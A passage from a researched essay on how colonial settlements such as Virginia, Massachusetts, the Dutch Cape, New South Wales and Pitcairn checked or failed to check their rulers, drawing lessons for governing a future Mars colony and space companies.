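The deputies kept pressing for published laws because magistrates still decided many punishments at their own discretion. The Body of Liberties of 1641 barred officials from taking anyone's life, freedom or property except under an established law. Any man, including a servant or a foreigner, could bring a complaint to a public court or town meeting, and every man had the right to leave with his family unless there was a legal reason to stop him. The same document set the death penalty for worshipping another god.

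Religious dissenters had little protection. The General Court banished the minister Roger Williams in 1635 and the religious teacher Anne Hutchinson in 1637. Both went to what became Rhode Island, where Williams founded a colony without a state church. Another minister, Thomas Hooker, left voluntarily in 1636 and helped found Connecticut, which did not restrict the vote to church members. The elected government of Massachusetts later hanged four Quakers who had returned after banishment. Charles II ended the executions with an order in 1661.

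The Crown later took away Massachusetts's elected assembly. An English court annulled the colony's charter in 1684, and James II placed Massachusetts in the larger Dominion of New England, under an appointed governor. When news arrived in 1689 that James had fallen, Bostonians jailed the governor. A new charter in 1691 restored the assembly but kept a governor appointed by the Crown. It also replaced the church-membership test for voting with a property test, which allowed many men to vote whom the Puritan colony had excluded.

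### How scarce labour could win people a vote

The economist Elena Nikolova argues that elites in British America gave poor people the vote when they needed workers and took it away when they didn't. Most migrants to seventeenth-century Virginia could not afford the voyage, so they signed an indenture, a contract to work for several years in return for passage, food and lodging, with "freedom dues" of money or goods at the end. Generous dues could be enough to start a farm.

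But a planter had good reason to break these promises once the servant had arrived. He could extend the contract or refuse to pay the dues, and a government of planters could tax away whatever the servant later earned. Nikolova and Nikolova point out that the courts were full of the men servants needed to sue, and that seeking justice in England cost too much. Sensible people might therefore refuse to sign up. Letting workers vote made the promises more believable, because workers could then help remove burgesses who broke them.

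A wide vote had drawbacks for the planters, since poor voters might raise their taxes and would make cheating harder. On this theory, planters accept a wide vote as long as the profit from the extra workers it attracts outweighs these drawbacks. They will want to restrict the vote if they find workers elsewhere, or if enough settlers survive and have children.

Nikolova tested the idea in *Destined for Democracy?* (2015), using data on all thirteen colonies from their founding to the American Revolution. She measured voting restrictions by adding up the conditions for voting, such as owning land, earning a certain income or belonging to the right religion. Her main measure of labour supply was the Black share of the population, because enslaved workers replaced white migrants. Colonies that relied on white migrants had wider voting rights than those that relied on enslaved workers, even after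 she controlled for inequality and the colonies' starting conditions. Colonies with more men per woman, which had trouble producing their own workforce, also tended to restrict the vote less.

Virginia's history follows much of this pattern. Nikolova and Nikolova think all adult men, including servants, could vote in 1619. The assembly limited the vote to taxpaying freemen in 1657–58 and to landowners and householders in 1670. By then settlers were living longer, and English trade laws had reduced the demand for tobacco workers. Between 1680 and 1700 the Black share of the population rose from about 5% to more than a quarter, and in 1699 the assembly restricted voting to landowners. Former servants had once needed the vote as protection from planters, but those who acquired land and became planters themselves helped to exclude those who had not.

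The evidence for Virginia is suggestive, but a single colony over time is a weak test because slavery and voting restrictions could both have grown for other reasons. Nikolova and Nikolova partly addressed this by replacing the Black population share with Caribbean slave and sugar prices, which Virginians did not set, and found a similar pattern. It is less certain that servants ever voted. The 1619 rules referred only to "inhabitants", and a 1646 law fined men who failed to vote but exempted servants. The researchers take the exemption as a sign that servants could vote, but it could also mean that servants had no vote to cast.

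Massachusetts fits the theory less well. Nikolova argues that northern colonies could be selective about who voted because families settled there, had many children and grew wheat on small farms. That was true later, but the leaders introduced the church test in 1631, just after disease had killed perhaps 200 settlers, when labour was very scarce. They had already responded to the shortage by capping the wages of carpenters and other craftsmen, but workers still had plenty of bargaining power. Winthrop recorded a master who sold his oxen to pay a servant and then said he could not afford to keep him. The servant offered to work for more of the cattle, and suggested that once they were gone the master could work for him to earn them back. He might have been able to raise his wages without the vote. The freemen of Massachusetts won their assembly mainly because the charter already entitled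 them to one.

### Indenture and slavery

The need for workers also gave planters a motive to trap them. Hirschman noted that scholars have attributed both democracy and slavery to open land, and Virginia had both at the same time. Between two-thirds and three-quarters of its seventeenth-century migrants came as indentured servants. Ariosto notes in *Destination Mars* that masters could sell or lend them to other colonists, and that servants who ran away risked a longer term.

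A ship brought the first recorded Africans to Virginia in August 1619, weeks after the assembly first met. Elected burgesses later wrote slavery into law. Under a 1662 act, children took their mother's status, so an enslaved woman's children were slaves even if their father was free. The Massachusetts Body of Liberties allowed people to enslave prisoners taken in "just wars" and strangers sold to them. The assemblies protected some colonists from their rulers but also helped those colonists rule other people. Women could not vote in either colony, and the Native peoples whose land both colonies took had no say.

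An assembly therefore does not necessarily lead to wider democracy. The political scientist Jack Paine finds that European settlers elsewhere often formed a landed class that resisted giving anyone else the vote. His evidence from Africa, the British Caribbean and Iberian America also includes colonies that abolished their legislatures. Early arrivals on Mars might similarly win rights from a founder and then deny them to people who came later on worse contracts.

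### The five checks, and what Mars would lack

The table applies the five checks on power to each colony. Virginia before 1619 failed nearly all of them.

| Check | Virginia, 1610–1618 | Virginia after 1619 | Massachusetts Bay, 1630–1684 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exit | Death penalty for flight; few passes home | Available to free settlers; longer terms for runaway servants | Good; return ships and other colonies nearby |
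| Voice | Whipping, forced labour or death for critics | Elected assembly, with a narrower vote over time | Strong for church members; banishment for religious dissenters |
| Bargaining power of labour | Little under martial law, despite the shortage | Considerable for free workers; very little for enslaved people | Strong, despite early wage caps |
| Divided control of essentials | Very weak; most food came from the company store | Better; many settlers grew their own food | Good; separate farms, towns and churches |
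| Outside enforcement | Failed settlers; the company backed the code | Crown removed the company, but could impose governors | Weak at first; Crown later ended both executions and the assembly |

Virginia's worst years are the closest match for a Martian outpost, because most settlers ate from a common store and could not lawfully leave. But they had some options that Martians would lack. A settler who ran away could breathe outside and might find food or shelter with Native people, and the company threatened runaways with death to deter this. Free land later gave people a way to live without the company, since a family could support itself on fifty acres with an axe, some seed and a lot of work. A plot on Mars would be useless without equipment that might belong to the founder.

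Dissenters in Massachusetts could start again in Rhode Island or Connecticut, but banishing someone from the only settlement on Mars would mean killing them or paying for their passage home. Ships also returned to England every year, and perhaps a hundred of the settlers who reached Massachusetts in 1630 went straight back. A Mars colonist would have far fewer chances to leave and would still need a seat on the ship.

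Scarce labour might help Martians anyway. A founder who wanted a million people on Mars would have to persuade them to come, and reports of tyranny would put many off. Robert Zubrin, president of the Mars Society, which campaigns for settlement, told Ariosto that the settlements with the best ideas and most attractive societies would draw the most immigrants. His argument holds only if there is more than one settlement, and even then most of the bargaining power would belong to people still on Earth. Those already on Mars would benefit only if prospective immigrants cared how the colony treated its residents and could find out.

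Musk has suggested loans for people who cannot afford the trip, which Ariosto compares with indenture. A borrower on Mars would have the same problem as a Virginia servant, because the lender could change the terms after the voyage. A vote and a court outside the lender's control would help. But the founder might not always need new settlers. Virginia's planters narrowed the vote as they found other sources of labour, and robots or a growing number of children born on Mars could similarly weaken settlers' bargaining power.

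## The Dutch Cape and New South Wales: removing a governor from overseas

Colonists without an assembly could still complain to the people overseas who had appointed their governor. Settlers at the Dutch Cape did this in 1706, and that October the directors of the Dutch East India Company dismissed the governor in a letter that reached him the next year. In New South Wales a century later, the garrison overthrew the governor London had sent to control it, and the British government took nearly two years to restore its authority. The main difference between the two colonies was whether the soldiers obeyed the authorities overseas.

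### How the Company governed the Cape

The Dutch East India Company held a monopoly on Dutch trade east of the Cape of Good Hope. Seventeen directors ran it from the Netherlands, and a governor-general at Batavia, now Jakarta, managed its Asian posts. In 1652 the Company opened a supply station at the Cape for ships sailing between the Netherlands and Batavia. Five years later it began releasing employees from their contracts to farm there as "free burghers". By 1700 the settlement had about 1,500 Europeans and slightly more slaves, according to Country Studies' *Emergence of a Settler Society*.

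The governor chaired both the rule-making council and the highest court, and the same officials sat on both. Green (2022), in *Creating the Cape Colony*, notes that settlers had no formal representation above the district level. He writes that the Company wanted cheap supplies for its ships and spent as little as it could on the colony. Historians he cites say that it bought the farmers' produce at prices it set and resold it to passing ships for much more.

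The directors tried to restrain their officials. In 1668 they barred the Cape's commander and council from farming more than a small garden or keeping more cattle than they needed themselves, and in 1699 they forbade councillors to trade in cattle. A prosecutor called the Independent Fiscal, who took no orders from the governor, was supposed to keep watch on him. But councillors swore an oath of secrecy, and nobody could publish a document without the governor's order, so the settlers never learned of these rules. They had to argue without knowing that their governor was breaking the Company's own law, whereas the freemen of Massachusetts had won their dispute with Winthrop by reading their charter.

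### Van der Stel and the petitioners

Willem Adriaan van der Stel succeeded his father as governor in 1699. He soon owned 1,000 cattle and 18,800 sheep, and his estate produced about 32,000 litres of wine a year. Other officials also farmed on a large scale. South African History Online's *Burghers were victorious in their struggle against Cape Governor* reports that by 1705 twenty of them owned a third of the colony's farmland.

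Officials who set the terms of trade had an advantage over the farmers they competed with. The burghers accused van der Stel of using the Company's workers, slaves and materials on his estate, and of forcing bakers to buy his wheat. They also said he made poor farmers sell him their wine cheaply, resold it to foreign ships at an enormous profit, and expected bribes before issuing title deeds. He later disproved some of the charges, but not those about his farming or his use of Company labour.

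Adam Tas, a farmer who had trained as a bookkeeper, drafted a petition to the directors dated 5 January 1706. HiPSA's *Dagboek van Adam Tas 1705-1706* says that 63 of the colony's 550 free burghers signed it. A month later, van der Stel learned that settlers had already complained to Batavia, and guessed that they would write to the Netherlands too. He responded by commissioning a testimonial to his own honesty and kindness, which received 240 names.

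In his commentary on the diary, published in Tas's *Dagboek* (1970), the historian Leo Fouché explains how the governor got the signatures. The governor invited the townspeople to the castle for wine, beer and tobacco, and a clerk mumbled a few sentences of the document before asking them to sign. In the countryside, the magistrate collected signatures at a table with a sword and pistols on it. Another historian, Edgar, had argued that a tyrant could hardly have persuaded nearly half the free population to vouch for him. Fouché replied that a tyrant could do so easily, because nobody at the Cape could sell wine, grain or meat without the governor's permission. Fouché's argument is stronger. If a founder on Mars controlled everyone's income, people on Earth would learn very little from a petition, or even a public vote, in the founder's favour.

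On 28 February 1706 an armed party arrested Tas without a warrant and seized his desk, which contained a draft of the petition. He spent more than thirteen months in prison. Van der Stel threatened the ringleaders with death and arrested other signatories. According to Tas's *Dagboek*, the panel that questioned them included several of the officials they had accused. The governor listened from behind a door, and the panel consulted him when it got stuck. He had the magistrate prosecute in place of the Fiscal, who had neglected his own duties and could not easily resist. Thirteen prisoners withdrew their accusations.

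Van der Stel also deported four signatories to Amsterdam. This was a mistake because a ship's physician in the same fleet had hidden the signed petition and gave it to one of the deported men once they were at sea.

The settlers who stayed behind could defy the governor while they waited for an answer. In September armed farmers rode into the village of Stellenbosch and stayed all day, jeering at the magistrate. When soldiers came to arrest the leaders, nobody would sell the soldiers food, and the magistrate had to kill his own goats to feed them. Several wanted men hid in the countryside. In a sealed habitat, the ruler could withhold food more easily than the protesters could, and there would be few places to hide.

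### Seventeen months from petition to removal

The directors dismissed van der Stel and three other officials in a letter of 30 October 1706. He gave up power the following June.

| Stage | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Petition waits for a fleet | 5 January to 4 April 1706 | 89 |
| Voyage to the Netherlands | 4 April to 27 July 1706 | 114 |
| Inquiry and decision | 27 July to 30 October 1706 | 95 |
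| Letter waits for a ship to sail | 30 October to 25 December 1706 | 56 |
| Voyage to the Cape | 25 December 1706 to 16 April 1707 | 112 |
| Handover | 16 April to 3 June 1707 | 48 |
| Total | | 514 |

Sailing and waiting for ships took 371 of the 514 days. With radio, the same inquiry and handover would have taken less than five months. Private letters brought the news to the Cape in February 1707, and South African History Online describes a young man galloping through Stellenbosch shouting "Victorie! Victorie!" But van der Stel pretended not to believe it and carried on as before until the official letter came.

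The directors had their own reasons to act. They had begun an inquiry in 1705 after hearing rumours, and they worried that a governor who spent weeks at his farm might lose the station to an enemy. They also feared that the Company's opponents would raise his treatment of the burghers in the States-General, the Dutch parliament. Ships' officers who had spent two months at the Cape told them how the governor had collected his 240 names. Without these outside witnesses, the directors would have had to judge between conflicting documents from the colony.

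No soldiers came with the letter, but the garrison belonged to the Company, and van der Stel had no force that would have fought the Company for him. He could still delay his departure. Fouché notes in Tas's *Dagboek* that van der Stel ignored the order to leave at once, that the council helped him, and that the man who took over was his relative. He sailed in April 1708, ten months after giving up his powers.

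Van der Stel's punishment was mild. The Company took back his estate and split it into four farms, but he kept a good deal of wealth and never had to repay what he had taken. The Company also banned its officials from owning land or trading in farm produce. Fouché blames the directors for the scale of the earlier abuses, because they had never checked whether anyone was obeying their orders. The burghers neither asked for nor got an assembly. When settlers again accused officials of corruption in the late 1770s, the directors made only minor concessions. The indigenous Khoekhoe and enslaved people had no part in the petition. It did accuse the governor of taking cattle from the Khoekhoe by force, but the burghers raised this partly because the Khoekhoe had retaliated against settlers.

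### The soldiers who deposed Governor Bligh

Britain founded New South Wales in 1788 as a penal colony. It was a state project with no shareholders, and its governor answered to ministers in London. The colony had no legislature until the 1820s. The New South Wales Corps, a regiment raised for the purpose, guarded it.

The regiment's officers became its leading merchants. Ships' captains wanted payment they could use elsewhere, and the officers, unlike most other colonists, could draw on their pay in London. They pooled their money to buy whole cargoes and resold the goods at a large markup. Rum was so scarce and popular that employers used it to pay workers. For almost three years in the 1790s the regiment's commanders also ran the colony, and they gave fellow officers land and convict labourers. Later governors tried to curb the officers' trade but depended on the same officers to enforce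 their orders.

William Bligh arrived as governor in 1806 with instructions to control the trade in spirits, and he banned people from using spirits as payment. He also made enemies outside the rum trade by being abusive and high-handed and by threatening the leases of some Sydney householders. Many small farmers on the Hawkesbury River supported him.

In January 1808, a court tried John Macarthur, a rich landowner and former officer. The six Corps officers on the court took Macarthur's side against the judge, and Governor Bligh accused them of treasonable conduct. On 26 January the Corps' commander, Major George Johnston, marched several hundred soldiers to Government House and arrested Bligh. Macarthur had written a petition asking Johnston to make the arrest, though most of the signatories probably signed it afterward.

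Officers of the Corps governed until Lachlan Macquarie took office on 1 January 1810, 706 days after the coup. The British government was fighting Napoleon, and it had to receive the news, choose a governor and find him a regiment. His voyage took seven months. Macquarie met no resistance. He sent the Corps home and cancelled the rebels' appointments and land grants, though he later renewed many of the grants. In 1811 a court martial convicted Johnston of mutiny but only dismissed him from the army, and he went back to New South Wales to farm. Macarthur was a civilian, so a court martial could not try him. He stayed in England until 1817 because he faced arrest in the colony.

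The rebels never tried to break away from Britain. Johnston claimed to be acting for the King, and he and Macarthur sailed to London to defend themselves. The officers depended on the British government for their pay and careers, which probably explains why Macquarie did not have to fight them. Staff on a Martian base who were on contracts and expected to go home would have similar reasons to obey Earth. Permanent settlers would have fewer of these reasons, and people born there would have even fewer.

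| Check | Dutch Cape, 1699–1707 | New South Wales, 1806–1810 |
|---|---|---|
| Exit | Some for burghers, who could hide inland; very little for slaves | Very weak for convicts; expensive for free settlers |
| Voice | Weak; no assembly, and prison for petitioners | Weak; petitions but no assembly |
| Bargaining power of labour | Some for burghers, whose food and militia service the Company needed; very little for slaves | Weak for convicts; strong for soldiers |
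| Divided control of essentials | Mixed; burghers grew food, but officials controlled its sale | Mixed; many small farms, but officers dominated imports |
| Outside enforcement | Worked by letter in 17 months; mild penalties | Worked with a new regiment after 23 months; mild penalties |

Outside enforcement ended one bad government in each place, but it did not give the colonists a say in the next one. Macquarie had almost as much formal power as Bligh, and New South Wales did not elect any of its legislators until 1843. London was not necessarily defending liberty either, since it backed an autocratic governor against a self-interested garrison, and a colonist might reasonably have disliked both.

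### Company-states and space companies

Van der Stel and Johnston were both employees, but the founder of an off-world colony might be the one who appoints its governor. Complaints to head office would then go to the person with the most reason to ignore them. Settlers would need a government able to overrule the company.

Historians call colonial firms that both traded and governed "company-states". The English East India Company, chartered in 1600, raised armies, collected taxes and minted coins, and at one point ruled more people than the British state did. In *Engineering Territory* (2023), the political scientist Alina Utrata argues that Musk and Jeff Bezos, the founder of the rocket company Blue Origin, are reviving this model and that both expect companies to rule. She compares Musk's plan for a self-sufficient Mars with settler companies such as the Virginia Company, and Bezos's plan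 for huge orbiting habitats with the East India Company's trading empire.

Her evidence for what they intend is fairly thin. She cites the terms of service of Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet business, under which customers accept that no government on Earth has authority over activities on Mars. But the terms contain no claim that SpaceX would govern instead. In an article written after the 2024 American election, Utrata also cites a television comedy sketch in which Musk directs a Mars colony from SpaceX's headquarters. A comedy sketch is weak evidence of anyone's constitutional plans, and she acknowledges that Musk has repeatedly called for direct democracy on Mars.

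Utrata is more convincing about enforcement. She argues that a government relying on private companies to reach space may struggle to impose its rules there, even if the companies never acquire an army. She concedes that today's states are far stronger than the monarchies that chartered the old companies. An essay in Boston Review (2021) gives an example supporting both points. In December 2020, SpaceX went ahead with a rocket test against the orders of the Federal Aviation Administration, the American regulator, which then required an inspector on site for future launches. The regulator can easily send someone to Texas, but an inspector on Mars would probably depend on the company for transport and air.

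*Outsourcing the final frontier* (Marcuzzi and Terzi, 2026), a Bennett School paper from Cambridge, explains why governments might let a company become so powerful. SpaceX's share of the mass launched into orbit worldwide rose from under 10% in 2014 to nearly 80% in 2025. The United States needs SpaceX's rockets to compete with China, so it has little reason to restrain the company. Marcuzzi and Terzi expect firms on the Moon to take on jobs that normally belong to governments, such as setting safety rules and settling competing claims to resources. A company running a landing site might, for example, help decide how close its rivals can come. States have a legal duty to supervise their space companies, but they may not want to do so strictly.

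The paper finds that governments usually reformed the colonial companies only after a costly crisis. Britain began appointing a governor-general for the East India Company's territories in 1773, but did not take direct control of them until 1858. The Company had long protected itself in Parliament. In the 1690s an inquiry found that it had bribed politicians, and nearly a quarter of MPs owned its stock.

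Marcuzzi and Terzi see an early version of this dependence in a 2025 quarrel between Musk and President Trump. Trump threatened SpaceX's government contracts, and Musk threatened to retire the Dragon capsule, which the United States used to reach the International Space Station. Musk withdrew his threat within hours. The episode shows that each side could hurt the other, but a company that ruled territory would have more power than that.

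The comparison with the East India Company is weakest on money, because the Company paid its army largely by taxing millions of Indians. Marcuzzi and Terzi accept that space has no inhabitants to conquer or tax, but say that monopoly and state dependence can still build corporate power. That may be true of the launch market, but a company governing Mars could not fund an army from a few thousand settlers living on imported supplies. The founder's wealth would be in factories, launch pads and shares on Earth, where courts and police can reach it. Until the colony could support itself, a determined government could put more pressure on the founder than eighteenth-century ministers could put on a company with its own revenue in India.

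### Fast messages and slow ships

Radio would remove most of the delay that the Cape burghers suffered, if settlers could use it without the ruler's permission. If the habitat's software accepted commands from Earth, a sponsor could also cancel a governor's access to the air plant within half an hour, a power that neither Amsterdam nor London had. People in the habitat might be able to override the command by hand, but they would have to choose openly between the governor and the sponsor. But a founder on Earth could use the same connection to control the habitat without ever going there.

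Fast messages would not be enough if security staff seized a Martian town, as the New South Wales Corps seized control in Sydney in 1808. Even if Earth had a ship and crew ready, help could take from six months to almost three years, depending on the launch window. Britain took 23 months, well within that range, so distance alone does not make Mars much harder to police than Sydney was then.

But Britain had regiments and transport ships to spare, and its soldiers could breathe wherever they landed. No country has a force that could fight on Mars, and an expedition would need to bring its own shelter, air and food or persuade the rebels to let it in. Earth could stop sending cargo instead, but the rulers would probably be the last in the colony to go hungry. A crew could reach the Moon in three days, so a government would have a much better chance there of acting before a takeover became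 entrenched.

Removing a governor from overseas also requires transport. The Dutch directors sent their recall letter on a Company vessel, and the British government could order the navy to carry its troops. A government that wanted to remove a founder's governor from Mars might have to rely on the founder for transport. It could seize the rockets, but it would still need people who knew how to fly them. Marcuzzi and Terzi recommend keeping more than one launch provider in business even when this costs more. Their concern is national dependence, but a second company able to reach Mars would also give settlers another way to leave and help governments reach the colony. That company would need funding years before anyone knew whether it was needed.

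## Pitcairn Island and the record of small states

The Dutch Cape and New South Wales had thousands of inhabitants when their governors were removed. An early outpost on Mars might have a few dozen, who would all know one another. Pitcairn Island in the South Pacific has had a community nearly that small since 1790, and never more than about 250 residents. It has no airstrip, and Tahiti is more than 2,000 kilometres away. In its first fifty years, the community went through a series of killings and was then led by a popular patriarch and later by an impostor.

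### The mutineers, John Adams and Joshua Hill

Nine mutineers from the British naval ship Bounty settled Pitcairn with eighteen Polynesians, many of whom they had tricked or forced into coming. They burned the ship to avoid discovery, which left nobody a way off the island. The mutineers divided the land among themselves and used the six Polynesian men as servants. Fighting broke out after a mutineer whose partner had died took a Polynesian man's partner. By the end of 1800, twelve of the fifteen men had been killed, one had killed himself and one had died of asthma. Some of the women built a boat to escape, but it capsized.

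Cockell warns that anarchy in a space settlement would end in disaster, as it did on Pitcairn. But the mutineers had created much of the danger by giving the Polynesian men no land or rights.

John Adams, the only man left, led a community of about ten women and twenty children. He taught the children from the ship's Bible, held daily prayers and settled quarrels. An American sealing ship found them in 1808, and British captains who called in 1814 decided not to arrest him for mutiny. Adams was a founder, and his rule was authoritarian in the technical sense, since nobody had elected him or could have removed him. By most accounts he ruled gently, and the islanders called him father. But most of what historians know about the early killings comes from Adams himself, who told visitors several different versions.

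Adams died in 1829 without leaving any agreed way to choose a successor. Two years later Britain moved the whole community to Tahiti, where many soon died of disease, and the survivors returned within months. They were still unsettled when Joshua Hill, an adventurer in his late fifties, landed in October 1832 and said the British government had sent him.

Joshua Hill falsely claimed that the British government had sent him to Pitcairn, and nobody on the island could check. He got himself elected president, imprisoned islanders, had opponents flogged and expelled three Englishmen who had married into the community. He also boasted of a connection to the Duke of Bedford. In 1837 a British warship arrived, commanded by the duke's son, Lord Edward Russell, who had never heard of Hill. Hill still remained on the island until the navy took him away the following year.

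Hill ruled for about five years by claiming a commission he had invented, a lie that one letter from London could have exposed. On Mars, a radio message from Earth would expose a similar lie within an hour, unless only the commander could read such messages. He could then invent orders from Earth.

Later in 1838 the islanders, who numbered about a hundred, asked a visiting British captain for protection from the crews of passing whaling ships. He helped them draw up a short constitution. Everyone over 18 who had been born on the island or had lived there for five years could vote for a magistrate each year. This included women, who could not vote in New Zealand's national elections until 1893, and on paper it made the electorate one of the widest in the world. The magistrate had to keep a journal for visiting naval captains to inspect.

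### The 2004 trials

In 2004 Pitcairn had 47 residents, an elected mayor and council, and a British governor who lived in New Zealand. That year seven men, a third of the island's male population, stood trial there on 55 charges of sexual offences against children and young adults. On 24 October the court convicted six of them, including the mayor, Steve Christian, on a total of 35 charges. Six other men, who had moved abroad, faced 41 charges in separate proceedings.

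The abuse had gone on for decades. It came to light only because a constable from England, visiting in 1999 to train the island's police officer, took a statement from a teenage girl. Detectives then interviewed women who had grown up on Pitcairn. The defence argued that the mutineers had renounced Britain when they burned the Bounty, so British law did not apply. Britain's Privy Council, the final court of appeal, rejected this argument in 2006.

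Before 1999, a girl who wanted to report sexual abuse would have had to go to the suspects or their relatives, and then go on living beside the man's family. Brian Young, the island's magistrate from 1984 to 1991, was later convicted of rape. The governor never lived on the island, ships were infrequent, and teachers and pastors from outside usually left after a year or two.

The accused men had considerable bargaining power, because ships cannot dock at Pitcairn and strong men had to row or steer the longboats that brought in people and cargo. Their supporters warned that jailing them would end the settlement. Scarce labour, which had helped servants in Virginia bargain with their masters, helped to protect abusers on Pitcairn. A Martian colony might likewise be reluctant to jail its only reactor engineer.

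Most of the women who gave evidence had already emigrated and testified by video link. Hirschman found that leaving often weakens protest at home, but leaving made it safer for these women to speak. A colony that nobody had ever left would have no emigrants to testify.

Baldacchino (2012), in *Islands and despots*, quotes a detective on the Pitcairn case who wondered whether isolation explained the abuse: "Or was it just because they could?" The detective thought men would come to dominate any community that had no outside authority to turn to. That goes too far, since plenty of isolated villages have no such history, but it fairly describes how little stood in these men's way.

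Elections did not solve the problem. After Britain dismissed Steve Christian, his sister filled in as mayor, and then the islanders elected the only defendant acquitted in 2004. Christian's son Shawn, convicted in the later proceedings, served as mayor from 2014 to 2019 and took office again in January 2026. Pitcairn has few possible candidates among its roughly 35 residents, and people can change after prison. But victims are a minority of any electorate, and on Pitcairn many of the other voters were the offenders' relatives.

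None of this was authoritarian rule by the usual definition, because the islanders chose their leaders in competitive elections. Even if a tiny colony holds elections, a settler deciding whether to join should therefore also ask who would investigate the mayor.

### Are smaller states more democratic?

Pitcairn is famous largely because things went wrong there, so it can't show how often small communities end up under bad rulers. Political scientists have tried to answer that by comparing countries. Larry Diamond and Svetlana Tsalik found in 1999 that nearly three-quarters of states with under a million people were democracies, a much higher share than among larger states. Veenendaal (2013), in *Politics and democracy in microstates*, listed 40 such states using 2012 ratings from Freedom House, an American organisation that scores countries on political rights and civil liberties. Grouping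 his list by population gives the following:

| Population | States | Democracies | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100,000 | 12 | 12 | 100% |
| 100,000 to 250,000 | 9 | 8 | 89% |
| 250,000 to 500,000 | 8 | 6 | 75% |
| 500,000 to 1 million | 11 | 4 | 36% |

The bottom row contains only eleven countries, including Qatar, Bhutan and Equatorial Guinea, so the trend is weaker evidence than it looks. *The non-Democratic Microstates* attributes such cases to colonial histories that did little to encourage democracy and local traditions that hindered it. Qatar would probably not hold free elections even if it had a tenth of the population.

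Small democracies have also lasted. The political scientist Samuel Huntington counted 36 countries in the wave of democratisation between 1974 and 1990, but he left out those with under a million people. In *Why Small States Offer Important Answers to Large Questions*, Veenendaal and Corbett (2015) added 20 that he had left out. Freedom House still rated 19 of them as free, while many of Huntington's larger countries had become less democratic or stopped making progress. Cape Verde and São Tomé and Príncipe, two poor island states, have held competitive elections since the early 1990s. Angola, Mozambique and Guinea-Bissau, also former Portuguese colonies, went through civil war and repression.

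In the draft paper *Size and Democracy, Revisited*, Gerring and Zarecki (2011) reached the opposite conclusion. They noted that two of six earlier studies had found smaller countries more democratic, while the other four had found no clear relationship. They then compared 183 countries between 1820 and 2002 on a 21-point scale of democracy. Among countries with similar wealth and religion and the same island status, a population ten times larger was associated with a score about 1 point higher. Being an island was associated with a score about 3 points higher, as much as the model would predict from a population more than a thousand times larger. On this account, small states look democratic mainly because so many are islands.

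The advantage of size came mostly from the largest countries. Those with over 100 million people scored about 3 points higher than those with under a million, but countries of 1 to 10 million scored only 0.4 points higher, which could easily be chance. The top group contains very few countries, and some have changed since. Gerring and Zarecki used India as a leading example of a country whose large size had helped keep it democratic. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) now classes India and Indonesia as autocracies, though Indonesia is a borderline case. Gerring and Zarecki also had to fill in missing scores for the smallest states from other sources. Their paper is therefore weak evidence about the difference between a state of 10,000 people and one of a million.

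More important for a colony, its results also link larger populations to faster escapes from autocracy, by roughly a fifth for every tenfold increase, but show no clear effect of population on how often democracies broke down. If that holds for settlements, a small one would be no more likely than a large one to lose its democracy, but would take longer to regain it. A small colony that starts out under its founder's control would probably also take longer to escape it.

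Comparing places within one country avoids some of the differences between nations. Gerring and Zarecki looked at 74,287 American elections and found closer races in larger electorates. Elections for governor, for instance, were closer than state senate elections in the same states, where districts had on average about a thirtieth as many people. But a governor is more powerful than a state senator, so ambitious challengers have more reason to run for governor whatever the size of the electorate.

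### Behind the formal institutions

All these comparisons depend on ratings, which measure whether a country holds elections better than they measure whether people dare to criticise the winner. Erk and Veenendaal, in *Is Small Really Beautiful?*, argue that Freedom House's scores miss the informal power that decides a lot in tiny states, and that such states are unlikely to be liberal democracies. This criticism is strong, but it can't show that small states are worse than large ones, because ratings miss informal power in large countries too.

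Researchers who have worked in small states describe politics built on personal ties. Veenendaal and Corbett report vote-buying and jobs for supporters in parts of the Pacific and the Caribbean. They also describe electorates of a few hundred people in which many voters are related to the candidates. In Seychelles the government controlled the national broadcaster and the only daily newspaper. Michael Misick, premier of the Turks and Caicos Islands, a British territory of about 30,000 people, was also minister for tourism, aviation and planning. At the same time he was an estate agent and a director of property companies. He resigned in 2009 after an inquiry found signs of systematic corruption, and Britain suspended the islands' self-government for three years.

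Personal politics does not always keep one person in power. Nauru, which has about 10,000 people, changed presidents nine times in the 1990s and had five presidencies in 2003 alone. Without strong parties to hold them, its politicians kept switching sides, so few presidents stayed in office long enough to become dictators.

Baldacchino, who studies islands, describes politicians who controlled almost every decision on their island for years while its democratic institutions stayed in place. He also stresses the pressure neighbours put on one another, and argues that small islands can be wonderful places to live for people who conform. He draws on *Size and Democracy* (1973), in which Robert Dahl and Edward Tufte proposed that people in small communities are more likely to follow a "single code" of behaviour. Everyone can see who breaks it, and punishment can be as simple as not being invited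 to dinner. People who dislike the code tend to move away, leaving those who stay even more alike. Baldacchino admits that his evidence is piecemeal, and he doesn't claim that small islands are secret autocracies. But the high emigration from many of them is at least consistent with his view.

### What smallness does to power

Ancient Greek writers thought that self-government needed a small population. According to Veenendaal, Plato set the ideal number of citizens at 5,040, which with women, children and slaves meant a city of perhaps 50,000, and Aristotle said that citizens had to know one another's characters to choose officials well. On a small island, voters can still know their officials personally. A voter can raise a complaint with the president at the shop, and an official who buys an expensive boat will have to explain where the money came from. Hatohobei, a state within the Pacific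 country of Palau, has about 100 voters and a legislature of nine, so about one voter in eleven is a legislator and politicians are easy to reach.

Organising is also easier, because a hundred people can meet in one room and do not need a newspaper or a party to find out that most of them want the leader gone. But the leader's supporters can organise just as easily. James Madison, who helped write the American constitution, argued that a small society has fewer parties and interests, so a majority can more easily form and carry out plans to oppress everyone else.

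A small population also produces fewer rivals. Suppose one adult in a hundred is willing and able to challenge a ruler in public. If these people are distributed at random, a settlement of 100 adults has a 37% chance of having none (0.99¹⁰⁰). With 1,000 adults, the chance falls to about 0.004%. The one-in-a-hundred rate is invented, and it might be lower on Mars, since a sponsor choosing a crew would probably prefer people who get along with management.

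A small population also has few independent offices. The economist Arthur Lewis, who came from St Lucia, described an island of 50,000 or 100,000 people under one dominant party, where nearly everyone needs something from the government. Civil servants are afraid, the police avoid trouble, the unions have ties to the party, and the newspaper relies on government advertising, so no one has to ban the opposition. In a settlement of 200, the judge might also be the dentist and a friend of the governor. If settlers also got their air, housing and pay from one organisation, they would have even more reason to stay quiet.

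Hven, an island that now belongs to Sweden, shows how a founder could use these advantages. In 1576 the King of Denmark gave it to the astronomer Tycho Brahe for life, and Brahe built one of the best research centres of the age there. Baldacchino recounts that each of the island's 40 farms owed him two days of unpaid work a week, from sunrise to sunset. Some of the peasants abandoned their farms and left in the winter of 1578. At Brahe's request, the King then issued a letter forbidding them to leave. Brahe was able to get this ban even though Hven was close to the mainland and its people, unlike off-world colonists, could breathe outdoors. He left in 1597, after a new king had withdrawn his support.

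### Islands, British rule and protectors

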